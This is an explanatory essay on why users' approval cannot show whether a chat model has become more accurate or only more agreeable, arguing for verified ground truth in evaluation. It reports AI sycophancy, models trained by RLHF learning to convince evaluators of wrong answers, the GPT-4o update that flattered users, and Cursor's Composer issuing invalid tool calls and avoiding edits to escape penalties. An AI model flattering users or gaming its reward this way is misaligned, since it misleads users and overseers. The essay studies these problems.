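# Telling Whether a Model Is Improving or Only Becoming More Agreeable: Why Verified Ground Truth Is Needed

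## Accuracy, agreeableness and approval

Chat models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. Companies update these models several times a year, and before each update they have to decide whether the new version is better than the old one. Much of their evidence comes from users. If users press the thumbs-up button more often for the new version, or choose its answers when they see both versions side by side, that looks like a reason to release it.

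Version 2 of a model may get more thumbs-up than version 1 because it is right more often. It may also be right exactly as often as before, or less often, and have become better at pleasing or convincing users. The users' ratings would be the same in either case, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone who relies on the answers for a tax return or a dose of medicine.

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are correct. Approval is any sign that a person accepts an answer, such as a thumbs-up, a vote for one answer over another, a programmer's decision to keep a suggested line of code, or continued use of the product. Agreeableness is a model's tendency to please its users and endorse their views whether or not those views are right. Researchers call its harmful form sycophancy. Persuasiveness is an answer's ability to make people believe it, whether or not it is correct.

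An answer's accuracy does not determine whether the user approves of it. Suppose a shopkeeper has raised the price of a £50 coat by 20 percent and is planning a sale. The shopkeeper writes that the coat must now cost £60, and the model confirms it, which is right and welcome. The shopkeeper then writes that taking 20 percent off in the sale will bring the price back to £50. If the model replies that the sale price will be £48, because the discount applies to the higher price, its answer is right but unwelcome, especially if the shopkeeper has already printed the signs. If the model agrees that the price will be £50, its answer is wrong but welcome, and a thumbs-up for it would be sincere. Of the three answers, only the £48 one is likely to get a thumbs-down, even though it is correct.

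### Agreeing with a user and convincing a user

The wrong reply about the coat repeats what the shopkeeper already believed. A model can also agree implicitly. If the shopkeeper had asked for a sign announcing a return to the old price, and the model had written one without comment, it would have accepted the same mistake. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) call this premise endorsement in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*.

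A wrong answer can also win approval from someone who had no prior belief. Suppose the shopkeeper asks what the coat will cost in the sale, and the model answers £50 because a rise and a cut of the same percentage cancel out. The argument is neat but wrong, and a busy reader may well accept it, even though the model has not deferred to the shopkeeper. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) attributes such answers to a gap between what is correct and what looks correct to humans. It uses the term "U-Sophistry" for cases where a model learns to exploit that gap without its developers intending it.

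Both kinds of answer can occur in one conversation. To separate them, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, borrow a distinction from linguistics between the content of the model's arguments and the way it manages the conversation through tone, validation and responsiveness. A reply can praise the user's insight and, in the next sentence, argue against their opinion.

The difference matters to an evaluator because a test for one can miss the other. To test for agreement, the evaluator asks the model the same question twice, once with the user's opinion attached and once without. If the answer changes, the opinion is the likely cause. The evaluator has to repeat this over many questions because a model's answers can also vary at random. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) bases its definition of sycophancy on this comparison, so agreement is not sycophantic if the model would have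 given the same answer anyway. But the false argument about cancelling percentages would pass this test because the model produces it with or without an opinion in the question.

The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that people accept as right. To measure it, an evaluator needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong, and human readers who judge them without seeing the marks. If the readers already held the mistaken belief that an answer repeats, the evaluator can't tell whether they accepted it because they agreed with it or because it persuaded them.

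### Courtesy and justified agreement

Politeness and agreement are not faults in themselves. Li and colleagues propose that a response counts as sycophantic only if three conditions hold. The user must give a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a claim to expertise, the response must shift toward that cue, and the shift must make the answer worse, for instance by dropping a needed correction, overstating certainty or leaving out relevant alternatives. A model that tells the shopkeeper it was wise to check before the sale, and that the price will be £48, has been polite without making the answer worse.

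Researchers disagree about where politeness ends and sycophancy begins. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, distinguish sycophancy toward a user's positions from sycophancy toward the user as a person, which covers flattery and soothing the user's feelings. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) draws a similar line between "substantive" and "social" sycophancy and points out that the social kind need not involve any change in the model's judgement. However that dispute is resolved, anyone comparing two versions of a model has to account for warmth, because users may give more thumbs-up to a friendlier but equally accurate version. Its makers may be right to prefer that version, but they would be wrong to report that it had become more accurate.

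When a user has the facts right, agreeing with them is correct. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, use *c* for the user's claim, *y* for the model's response and *y\** for the true answer. Agreement is genuine when *y* = *c* = *y\**, and sycophantic when *y* = *c* but *c* ≠ *y\**. In the exchange about the sale, *c* is £50 and *y\** is £48, so a reply of £50 is sycophantic agreement. They count only questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt is neutral. Otherwise, a model that cannot do percentages would appear sycophantic.

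A model should also change its mind when a user gives it reason to. If the shopkeeper explains that the till works out the discount on the old price, and so takes £10 off, then £50 is correct and the model should say so. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, consider such revision generally useful. The fault, in their view, is giving a user's unsupported assertion more weight than its evidence deserves. They judge a revision by the support available at the time, not by whether the answer was correct, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion is sometimes true.

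These definitions give different results when a user guesses correctly without offering evidence and the model abandons a wrong answer for the right one. This is sycophancy by the test in *THESIS-MoE*, because the user's stated belief caused the change. Shapira and colleagues would also fault the model for the weight it gave to a guess. Vennemeyer and colleagues would exclude the case, because the model did not have the right answer under a neutral prompt. The accuracy score rises regardless. An evaluator who wants to know both whether a model is right and whether it is right for a sound reason therefore has to measure the two separately.

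### How a chat model is trained and released

Approval gets into a chat model during training, and then into the tests of the finished version.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text to predict the next piece of it. The result, called a base model, continues text and does little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, prompted with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced George W. Bush's name, followed by a jumble of dates, laws and scraps of web pages.

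The developer then fine-tunes the base model to imitate good answers that people or existing models have written. After this, the model answers a question instead of continuing it.

In the third stage, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them or pick the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people would like any given answer. This makes approval a training signal. As Lambert notes, the winning answer is often incorrect. It only has to be preferred to the alternatives, which may also be wrong.

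In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Usually a penalty keeps the chat model from drifting too far from where it started. Companies use a reward model because they can't afford to have people read every answer. Wen and colleagues distinguish three easily confused quantities: whether an answer is correct, how a human evaluator rates it, and what score it earns in training. The training score approximates the evaluator's rating, which is itself an opinion, often formed in a hurry, about whether the answer is correct.

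Developers also train models on signals other than approval. OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and then published an account of its methods. That account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists several things its reward signals are meant to capture, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. In mathematics and programming, developers can also use what Lambert calls verifiable rewards, which come from automatically checking the result instead of predicting what people will prefer. Many requests can't be checked this way, and preferences still influence how models are trained to answer them.

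After training a candidate model, the company decides whether to release it. OpenAI says it first runs offline tests, in which the candidate completes tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat before any user sees it. Staff who know the intended behaviour well spend time talking to the candidate, and others test its safety. The last check is an A/B test, in which OpenAI randomly gives some users the new version, keeps others on the old one, and compares how the two groups behave. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. This is the second point at which OpenAI uses approval, this time to test the result of training.

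*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes RLHF in production as a continuing process in which developers keep updating the preference data, the reward models and the evaluation prompts. Lambert writes that, depending on the application, the votes users cast in the product may go into the next round of training or may serve only to compare versions. A company that uses them for both trains the model to win users' approval and then judges the training by that approval.

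### Ground truth and the tests built on it

Measuring accuracy requires ground truth, which is the correct answer or real outcome against which an evaluator scores a model's output. The term also has a weaker technical sense. The ISO/IEC international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines it as the "value of the target variable for a particular item of labelled input data", meaning whatever label the dataset gives that item. A note in the standard adds that the label need not match the real world. Under that definition, a thumbs-up could count as ground truth if the dataset used it as the label.

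Requiring the ground truth to be verified closes that loophole. Ground truth is verified if the process that established it depends neither on the outputs of the model under evaluation nor on its users' satisfaction. For example, a pocket calculator can verify the price of the coat, but the shopkeeper's thumbs-up can't, nor can asking the model to check its own sum.

An evaluator usually writes the ground truth as a reference answer, which a grader then compares with the model's output. The grader may be a person, a simple program that looks for an exact match, or a model judge, which is a language model that grades a model's outputs. A model judge that has a reference answer mainly has to compare the output with it, but a judge without one has to decide for itself what the correct answer is, and may be wrong. In its guidance for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced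 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

The test questions also need to be held out, which means the developer doesn't use the tasks or their answers to train models, tune them or choose between candidates. The ISO/IEC standard likewise requires test data to share nothing with training and validation data. Developers can easily overlook the rule about choosing between candidates. If a company tries twenty candidates on one test and releases the top scorer, some of the winner's lead will be luck, and the company can no longer use that test to measure how much.

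Having somebody else run a test can keep it out of a developer's reach. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, announced a programme of this kind in July 2026. Data providers submit datasets that others cannot access, model developers submit their models, and the institute runs the tests in a closed environment. The programme began with three tests and results from a single model. But secrecy only guards against a model having seen the questions. A company could keep a thousand preference votes secret and never train on them, and they would still test how much people like its model rather than how accurate it is.

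## Why approval and self-grading cannot separate the two

An approval rate depends both on how often a model is right and on how readily people accept its answers. If users either accept or reject every answer, then

approval = P(correct) × P(accepted if correct) + P(wrong) × P(accepted if wrong)

where P means the share of cases. P(correct) is the model's accuracy, P(wrong) is the remainder, and P(accepted if wrong) is the false approval rate. The right-hand side has three unknowns: the accuracy and the two acceptance rates. A company that counts thumbs-up observes only the total on the left.

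Suppose the old version of a model is right on 70 percent of questions, and its users accept 90 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. Its approval is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40, or 75 percent. The company then trains two candidates to replace it. Version A is right 80 percent of the time, and users accept its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Version B is still right only 70 percent of the time, but its wrong answers are more convincing, and users accept 56.7 percent of them. For every 1,000 answers, the counts are:

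| | Right answers | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 700 | 630 | 120 | 75% |
| Version A | 800 | 720 | 80 | 80% |
| Version B | 700 | 630 | 170 | 80% |

A and B have the same approval rate, five points above the old version's. But B is worse for users than the old version, because they believe 170 wrong answers in every 1,000 instead of 120. Of the answers users accept, 84 percent are right for the old version, 90 percent for A, and 79 percent for B.

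A version could even become less accurate and still reach 80 percent approval. At 60 percent accuracy, this would happen if users accepted 65 percent of its wrong answers. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because even a million votes would measure the approval rate precisely without showing how many of the approved answers were right.

To tell A from B, an evaluator has to find out which answers are right. Checking 500 answers from each version against verified ground truth would show about 400 right answers from A and 350 from B. The evaluator could then count how many of the wrong answers users had accepted, which would be about 40 of A's 100 and 85 of B's 150.

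### Reusing the old acceptance rates

A company that has already measured the old version's acceptance rates might hope to use them to correct the new approval figure. Epidemiologists make a correction of this kind. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and explained how to adjust it for the test's errors. Applied to approval, the adjustment is

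accuracy = (approval − P(accepted if wrong)) ÷ (P(accepted if correct) − P(accepted if wrong))

For version A, the old rates give (0.80 − 0.40) ÷ (0.90 − 0.40), or 80 percent, which is correct. The same calculation gives 80 percent for version B, but B's true accuracy is 70 percent. The correction works only if users spot the new version's mistakes as reliably as they spotted the old version's. B is plausible because Wen and colleagues found that RLHF raised the false approval rate while barely changing accuracy.

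Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, studied the same mistake when model judges, rather than users, grade agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps). Evaluators often measure a judge's error rates once, on a hand-labelled sample, and reuse them for every agent. The paper derives the size of the resulting error and shows that it can reverse a ranking. If users accepted 60 percent of B's wrong answers, for example, the correction would put B's accuracy at 82 percent, above A's. In the paper's partly simulated test of four agents, reusing error rates gave estimates of an agent's success rate that were off by up to 24.5 points, and never produced the right ranking in 250 runs. The largest bias stayed below 0.3 points when the correction used human labels on a random sample of each agent's work.

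### A model as its own grader

The identity also holds when a model judge replaces the users. "Accepted" then means that the judge marks an answer as correct, and the false approval rate depends on which mistakes the judge shares with the model. A model that treats a 20 percent rise and a 20 percent cut as cancelling out will price the coat at £50, and it will probably mark £50 as correct when it grades its own answer.

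Suppose a judge has no reference answers, would get 800 of 1,000 questions right, and passes exactly those outputs that match its own answers. A copy of the judge would score 100 percent, although its accuracy is 80 percent. A model that answered every question correctly would score only 80 percent, because the judge would fail it on the 200 questions the judge gets wrong. Real judges are less extreme, since they can sometimes recognise a good answer they would not have found, but the scores alone don't show how often that happens.

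The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, distinguishes agreement from accuracy in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). A manufacturer may report accuracy only if it compares its test with a reference standard, the best available method for establishing who has the condition. Otherwise it should report "percent agreement". If a new test often disagrees with an imperfect older one, the new test may be worse or better, and according to the FDA no statistical method can determine which. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about model judges. It compares five judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students and warns that judges may agree because they share a bias. Only experts who grade independently can show whether the judges'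 scores follow expert opinion.

Medical researchers call the circular form of this problem incorporation bias. It arises when the test under study is part of the reference standard, and it makes the test look more accurate than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of how well X-rays and CT scans detect faults in a shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the doctors' decision to operate on the shunt. Doctors often look at the images before deciding, so the study partly compared the images with themselves.

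When the answers used to check a method aren't independent of it, later analysis can't fix the problem. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* reviewed studies of whether the tongue's appearance reveals a stroke patient's type under traditional Chinese medicine. The criteria for assigning a type either included the tongue's appearance or were not clearly independent of it. According to the review, no statistical adjustment could "restore the missing independence".

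When a model grades its own answer, it uses the answer as evidence that the answer is correct. Some users do the same. For example, a shopkeeper might accept an answer of £50 only because the argument that came with it sounded right.

An evaluator can avoid incorporation bias and still be misled if the grader and the model rely on the same flawed source. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, people made the labels by reading the same image the system analysed. Alkhattab and Bokhary found no sign that these readers had used the system's output, but the readers could not label inflammation that the image did not show. In a study of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed only 27 percent of the cases confirmed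 by examining the tissue. If an AI system matched 90 percent of the readers' positive labels and otherwise behaved as they did, it would find about 26 percent of the real cases.

One family of commercial dental products detected 92.3 percent of cases when the standard was a reading of the same X-ray, but 47.9 percent when specialists set the standard from a separate three-dimensional scan. The two studies also differed in size and patients, so the choice of standard may not explain the whole gap. A model judge from another company can resemble the readers of the same X-ray. It did not write the answers it grades, but it and the model that wrote them may have learned the same mistakes from similar text.

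### Estimating accuracy from several raters

Statisticians have estimated error rates without knowing the truth since the 1970s, which seems to contradict the claim that an evaluator needs verified labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records that contain observers' mistakes and no known true entry. Their procedure starts with a guess at the truth, such as the majority vote. It estimates each observer's error rates against that guess, revises the guess to give reliable observers more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Such methods are called latent-class methods because the true answer is a hidden, or latent, category.

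The procedure works because how often raters agree depends on how accurate they are. Suppose three raters each judge 90 percent of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1), which happens 82 percent of the time. An evaluator who observes 82 percent agreement can therefore work back to 90 percent accuracy, then correct the approval rate for the raters' mistakes. If the raters differ in accuracy, the three pairs give three agreement rates, which are enough to solve for each rater's accuracy.

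Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough to estimate error rates without knowing who is sick, if researchers apply both tests to two groups of people with different rates of disease. The results provide six independent frequencies, which match the six unknowns: the share of sick people in each group and the false positive and false negative rates of each test. Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in a school district study and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 percent of cases, close to the 3.0 and 3.3 percent that an earlier study found in patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis.

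Estimating raters' accuracy from their agreement requires several assumptions. One is that we already know the raters do better than chance, because two raters who agree 82 percent of the time could each be right 90 percent of the time or wrong 90 percent of the time. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies Dawid and Skene's method to model judges and uses the majority vote to choose between these two solutions.

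Hui and Walter also assume that each test has the same error rates in both groups. If an evaluator used answers from the old and new versions as the two groups and two raters as the tests, the evaluator would have to assume that raters accept wrong answers equally often from both versions, but whether they do is what the evaluator wants to find out. The method also requires the two groups to differ in their share of right answers, and the old version and B have the same share.

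The most important assumption is that, given the true answer, raters err independently of one another. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but it is much less reasonable for three people who all read the same persuasive argument.

Suppose three raters judge 1,000 answers from the old version, 300 of them wrong. A hundred of the wrong answers come with a neat false argument, like the one about cancelling percentages, and all three raters accept all 100. On the other 900 answers, each rater is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the other two. Each rater therefore accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones, like the users in the earlier example.

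A latent-class analysis of these votes estimates the model's accuracy at about 80 percent and the false approval rate at about 11 percent, but the true figures are 70 and 40 percent. The analysis counts the hundred convincing answers as right because the raters accepted them unanimously, as they normally do only with right answers. The raters' shared mistake also makes them look slightly better than before, because their agreement rises from 82 to 84 percent while their accuracy falls from 90 to 81 percent. The estimates fit the votes perfectly apart from sampling noise, so the evaluator can't detect the error from the fit.

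*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that if raters' errors may depend on one another in any way, any set of votes is compatible with any accuracy from 0 to 100 percent. For example, if the votes have nothing to do with the truth, right and wrong answers attract the same pattern of votes, so the evaluator sees the same votes whatever the share of right answers. The evaluator can't rule this out from the votes. Assuming that right answers get at least as many accepting votes as wrong ones doesn't help, because the numbers could still be equal. Independence is a poor assumption for model judges too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

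Chen and colleagues show that outside calibration can narrow the range of possible accuracies. Suppose tests against known answers establish that raters accept at least 90 percent of right answers and reject at least 40 percent of wrong ones. An approval rate of 80 percent then means accuracy is between 50 and 89 percent. That range still includes both A and B, and the evaluator needs verified labels to calculate it.

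An evaluator may be unable to detect the shared errors and allow for them. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated about half a million data sets in which two of four medical tests shared errors. Standard checks flagged the right pair in only 10 to 12 percent of the data sets and wrongly flagged the other two tests, which were independent, in 50 to 65 percent. An analysis that assumed independence overstated the sensitivity of the tests that shared errors by a median of 9 points.

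Latent-class methods are still useful when the alternative is to trust a single fallible rater. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence is much better than treating one imperfect test as infallible. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of a three-judge estimate made without labels rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as the judges' mistakes became more dependent. An estimate that used human labels on a random tenth of the cases stayed within a point throughout. A three-point error may not matter in a rough estimate of one model's accuracy, but it could easily determine which of two versions looks better when they differ by two points.

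### Human judgements that happen to be right

Human judgements may fail to separate a truthful model from a merely convincing one even if every judgement in the data is right. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera would show after any sequence of actions, and people choose between plans by looking at the predicted video. Under some plans, a thief would take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false picture of it. To predict that picture correctly, the system must somehow represent the theft internally. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

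The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple cases, where people who watch the video can be sure what happened, but this does not ensure honest answers in complicated cases, because at least two different reporters would do perfectly in that training. The "direct translator" puts what the prediction system represents about the vault into human terms. The "human simulator" answers with what a person who watched the video would believe. In the simple cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and training favours neither. They would differ only where the video would fool a person, and the training data contains no such cases. If the people who label the data make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces those mistakes.

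If ordinary users would judge every question in a test correctly, a model that gives the truth and a model that gives whatever users would believe will get the same score. A test of simple addition, for instance, would not reveal that a model tells shopkeepers what they expect to hear about discounts. To distinguish the two models, the test has to include questions that users would misjudge, and the correct answers to those questions have to come from a source other than users' judgement.

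Christiano and colleagues agree that such labels would help the direct translator, but don't think they would be enough in the worst case. In one of their proposals, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. A reporter could still succeed in training by simulating a more thorough person, who checks for every trick a human operator might have thought of but misses any that no human could think of. Their aim is more ambitious than an evaluator's, since they want a training method that produces honest answers even to questions nobody can check. An evaluator comparing two versions needs only each version's share of right answers on questions that somebody can check, though a high share doesn't guarantee honest answers to the rest.

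### When approval is informative

Approval does track accuracy when users can easily check an answer, do check it, and the developer hasn't trained any model on their verdicts. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula to add up a column of receipts can compare the result with a total they already have. Suppose such users accept 98 percent of right answers and between 0 and 5 percent of wrong ones. If they approve 80 percent of the model's answers, its accuracy is between 80.6 and 81.6 percent. The evaluator still doesn't know exactly how often users approve wrong answers, but the rate is too low to change the estimate much.

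People who can check a program may not check it well. Wen and colleagues gave programmers ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, let them run it on their own test cases, and paid them more for right verdicts. In a pilot study, the programmers wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. An incorrect program can easily pass tests like those.

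Training a model on approval makes the problem worse because the model can learn what the checks miss. Wen and colleagues imitated the programmers' habits by rewarding a model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation among the verdicts themselves. After training, the model wrote some partly incorrect programs that passed every test the human evaluators devised. Wen and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Choosing between candidate versions of a model by people's votes also optimises for approval, though less strongly.

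A user may be able to check a spreadsheet formula in seconds but have no way to check an answer about drug interactions. A product's overall approval rate combines votes on both kinds of answer, so it could rise entirely because of answers that nobody checked.

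## Checking measures that come from users

Before relying on a measure of users' behaviour, an evaluator should find out who gave the signal, whether those people could check the answer, whether they did, and whether the developer trained the model on the same signal.

Users who give feedback are rarely a fair sample of all users. Meta's chatbot lets users add a heart, or "Love" reaction, to a message. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that only about 0.1 percent of messages get one. Hearts are most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often give them to end a chat. If a tenth of a chatbot's users ask about tax but almost none of them leave hearts, its tax answers could get much worse without visibly changing the number of hearts. An evaluator can check for this problem by comparing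 each type of request's share of the feedback with its share of the traffic.

It also matters whether the rater wrote the question. The shopkeeper who gives the £50 answer a thumbs-up already believed the price would be £50, a mistake that a separate rater might not share. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, therefore conjecture that models become more sycophantic when trained on people's ratings of answers to their own questions than when trained on independent raters' judgments, but they have not tested this.

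Whether users could check an answer depends on what they could see and do when they gave the signal. In many code editors, a grey suggestion appears as the programmer types, and pressing the Tab key accepts it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source version of such a system, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer has not pressed Tab within ten seconds. That is enough time to see whether the code looks like what the programmer meant to write, but usually not enough to run it. A suggestion that completes a mistaken plan will therefore look right to the programmer.

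To learn whether users checked a model's output, an evaluator can look for traces such as a test run or a later correction. Later signals are usually more informative. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reported that a new model for its Copilot coding assistant had a 12 percent higher acceptance rate and 20 percent more "accepted and retained characters". A programmer who finds a fault may delete the code, which lowers the second figure but not the first, though code with a bug that nobody has noticed still counts as retained.

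An A/B test doesn't remove these problems. The company assigns users to versions at random, so it can be confident that the new version caused any difference in approval. But in the earlier example, a perfect A/B test would show a five-point gain in approval for version B, which is no more accurate than the old version. The evaluator still has to audit whatever outcome the test recorded.

| Measure | How it can rise without a gain in accuracy | What to ask the company for |
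|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, hearts | Warmer tone, or more chat and fewer factual questions | Signals and traffic for each type of request |
| Acceptance rate | Fewer suggestions, or more plausible mistakes | Number of suggestions shown, and test results for accepted code |
| Preference votes | Longer, better formatted or more agreeable answers | Votes grouped by whether the voter could check, with the length of both answers |
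| A/B test | Any of these, depending on the outcome recorded | A list of outcomes, marked to show which ones the company also used in training |

### Training on accepted suggestions

Coding assistants show most clearly what happens when a company trains and tests a model on the same signal. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it on users' choices. In their simplified version, the model earns 0.75 points when a user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects one, and gets nothing when it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is

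0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Cursor's training favours showing a suggestion only when the user has more than a 25 percent chance of accepting it. Cursor releases the updated model, collects users' responses to it, and uses them for the next update. Each round takes one and a half to two hours.

The model that Cursor then made its default showed 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. If the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new model would show 790 over the same amount of work, and users would accept about 303. They would accept roughly the same number of suggestions but see about 213 fewer that they didn't want. That is a real improvement, and it was Cursor's stated aim. But these figures don't measure whether the accepted code was more often correct.

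RLinf describes the whole loop: collect users' decisions, train on them, run an A/B test of the acceptance rate, and release the new model if the rate has risen. The A/B test can detect when training fails to raise acceptance, but not when training raises it by making wrong suggestions look better.

RLinf did not have enough users to try this, so it replaced them with a model judge that scored each piece of code from 0 to 10. Training raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 4.5 to 6.9 on 1,000 tasks kept out of training. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 6.5. The small model may have become much better at writing code, or it may have only learned what earns high scores from the judge. The test tasks were new, but the test used the same kind of score as training. Running the code would help decide between these explanations.

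Cursor also trains Composer, its coding agent, on users' responses, and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe two ways the model gained reward without doing better work. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

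Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulated environment. They say that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is by definition better. But whether the reward does capture this is in question. The engineers could see the fall in edits on a chart, whereas a convincing wrong answer looks like a success in the company's data.

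Composer's reported gains include a 2.28 percent rise in edits that stay in the codebase and a 3.13 percent fall in dissatisfied follow-up messages. Both are better evidence than a press of the Tab key, because the user has had time to try the code. Before each release, Cursor also runs the new version on separate tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant losses. These tests can provide the check on accuracy that user reactions lack, if the tests' answers don't come from those same reactions.

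### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals for GPT-4o. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The same update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the thumbs ratings had probably added to the increase in sycophancy, but gave no measurements of how much each change contributed.

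The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before, but it hadn't asked these testers to look for it, and none of its release tests measured it. The company weighed the testers' concerns against the favourable results and released the update because users had responded well.

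The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had trained the model with thumbs ratings, so the thumbs ratings in the A/B test were not an independent check on it. The offline tests in subjects such as mathematics and coding provided separate evidence, but they also missed the problem. A model can solve equations as well as before and still encourage a user's bad decision. An evaluator who had added only a test of accuracy on neutral questions might therefore have approved this update too. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests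 to its release process and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good.

### Training on hearts

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account can't show how much the thumbs ratings mattered. Han and colleagues isolated the effect of one approval signal at Meta. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a response would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a chat model in the same way except for the weight they gave to predicted hearts. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. An A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version gave the changes in hearts, and Han and colleagues' other measurements gave the rest of this table:

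| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28 percent rise meant about 280 more per million responses. The training changed the model's style much more widely. Its tone became more cheerful, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The smaller gain is uncertain even with a million prompts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from less than 1 percent to almost 19 percent.

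The extra goodbyes came from a pattern in the training data. Users often gave a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The users really had enjoyed those conversations, but the model learned to copy the farewell. The version with the largest weight on hearts sometimes replied to gibberish by saying goodbye repeatedly.

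The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on the preferences of paid annotators, so it does not measure accuracy either. Its fall means the reward models predicted that annotators would like the new responses less and users would like them more. A company that looked only at hearts would have missed this disagreement.

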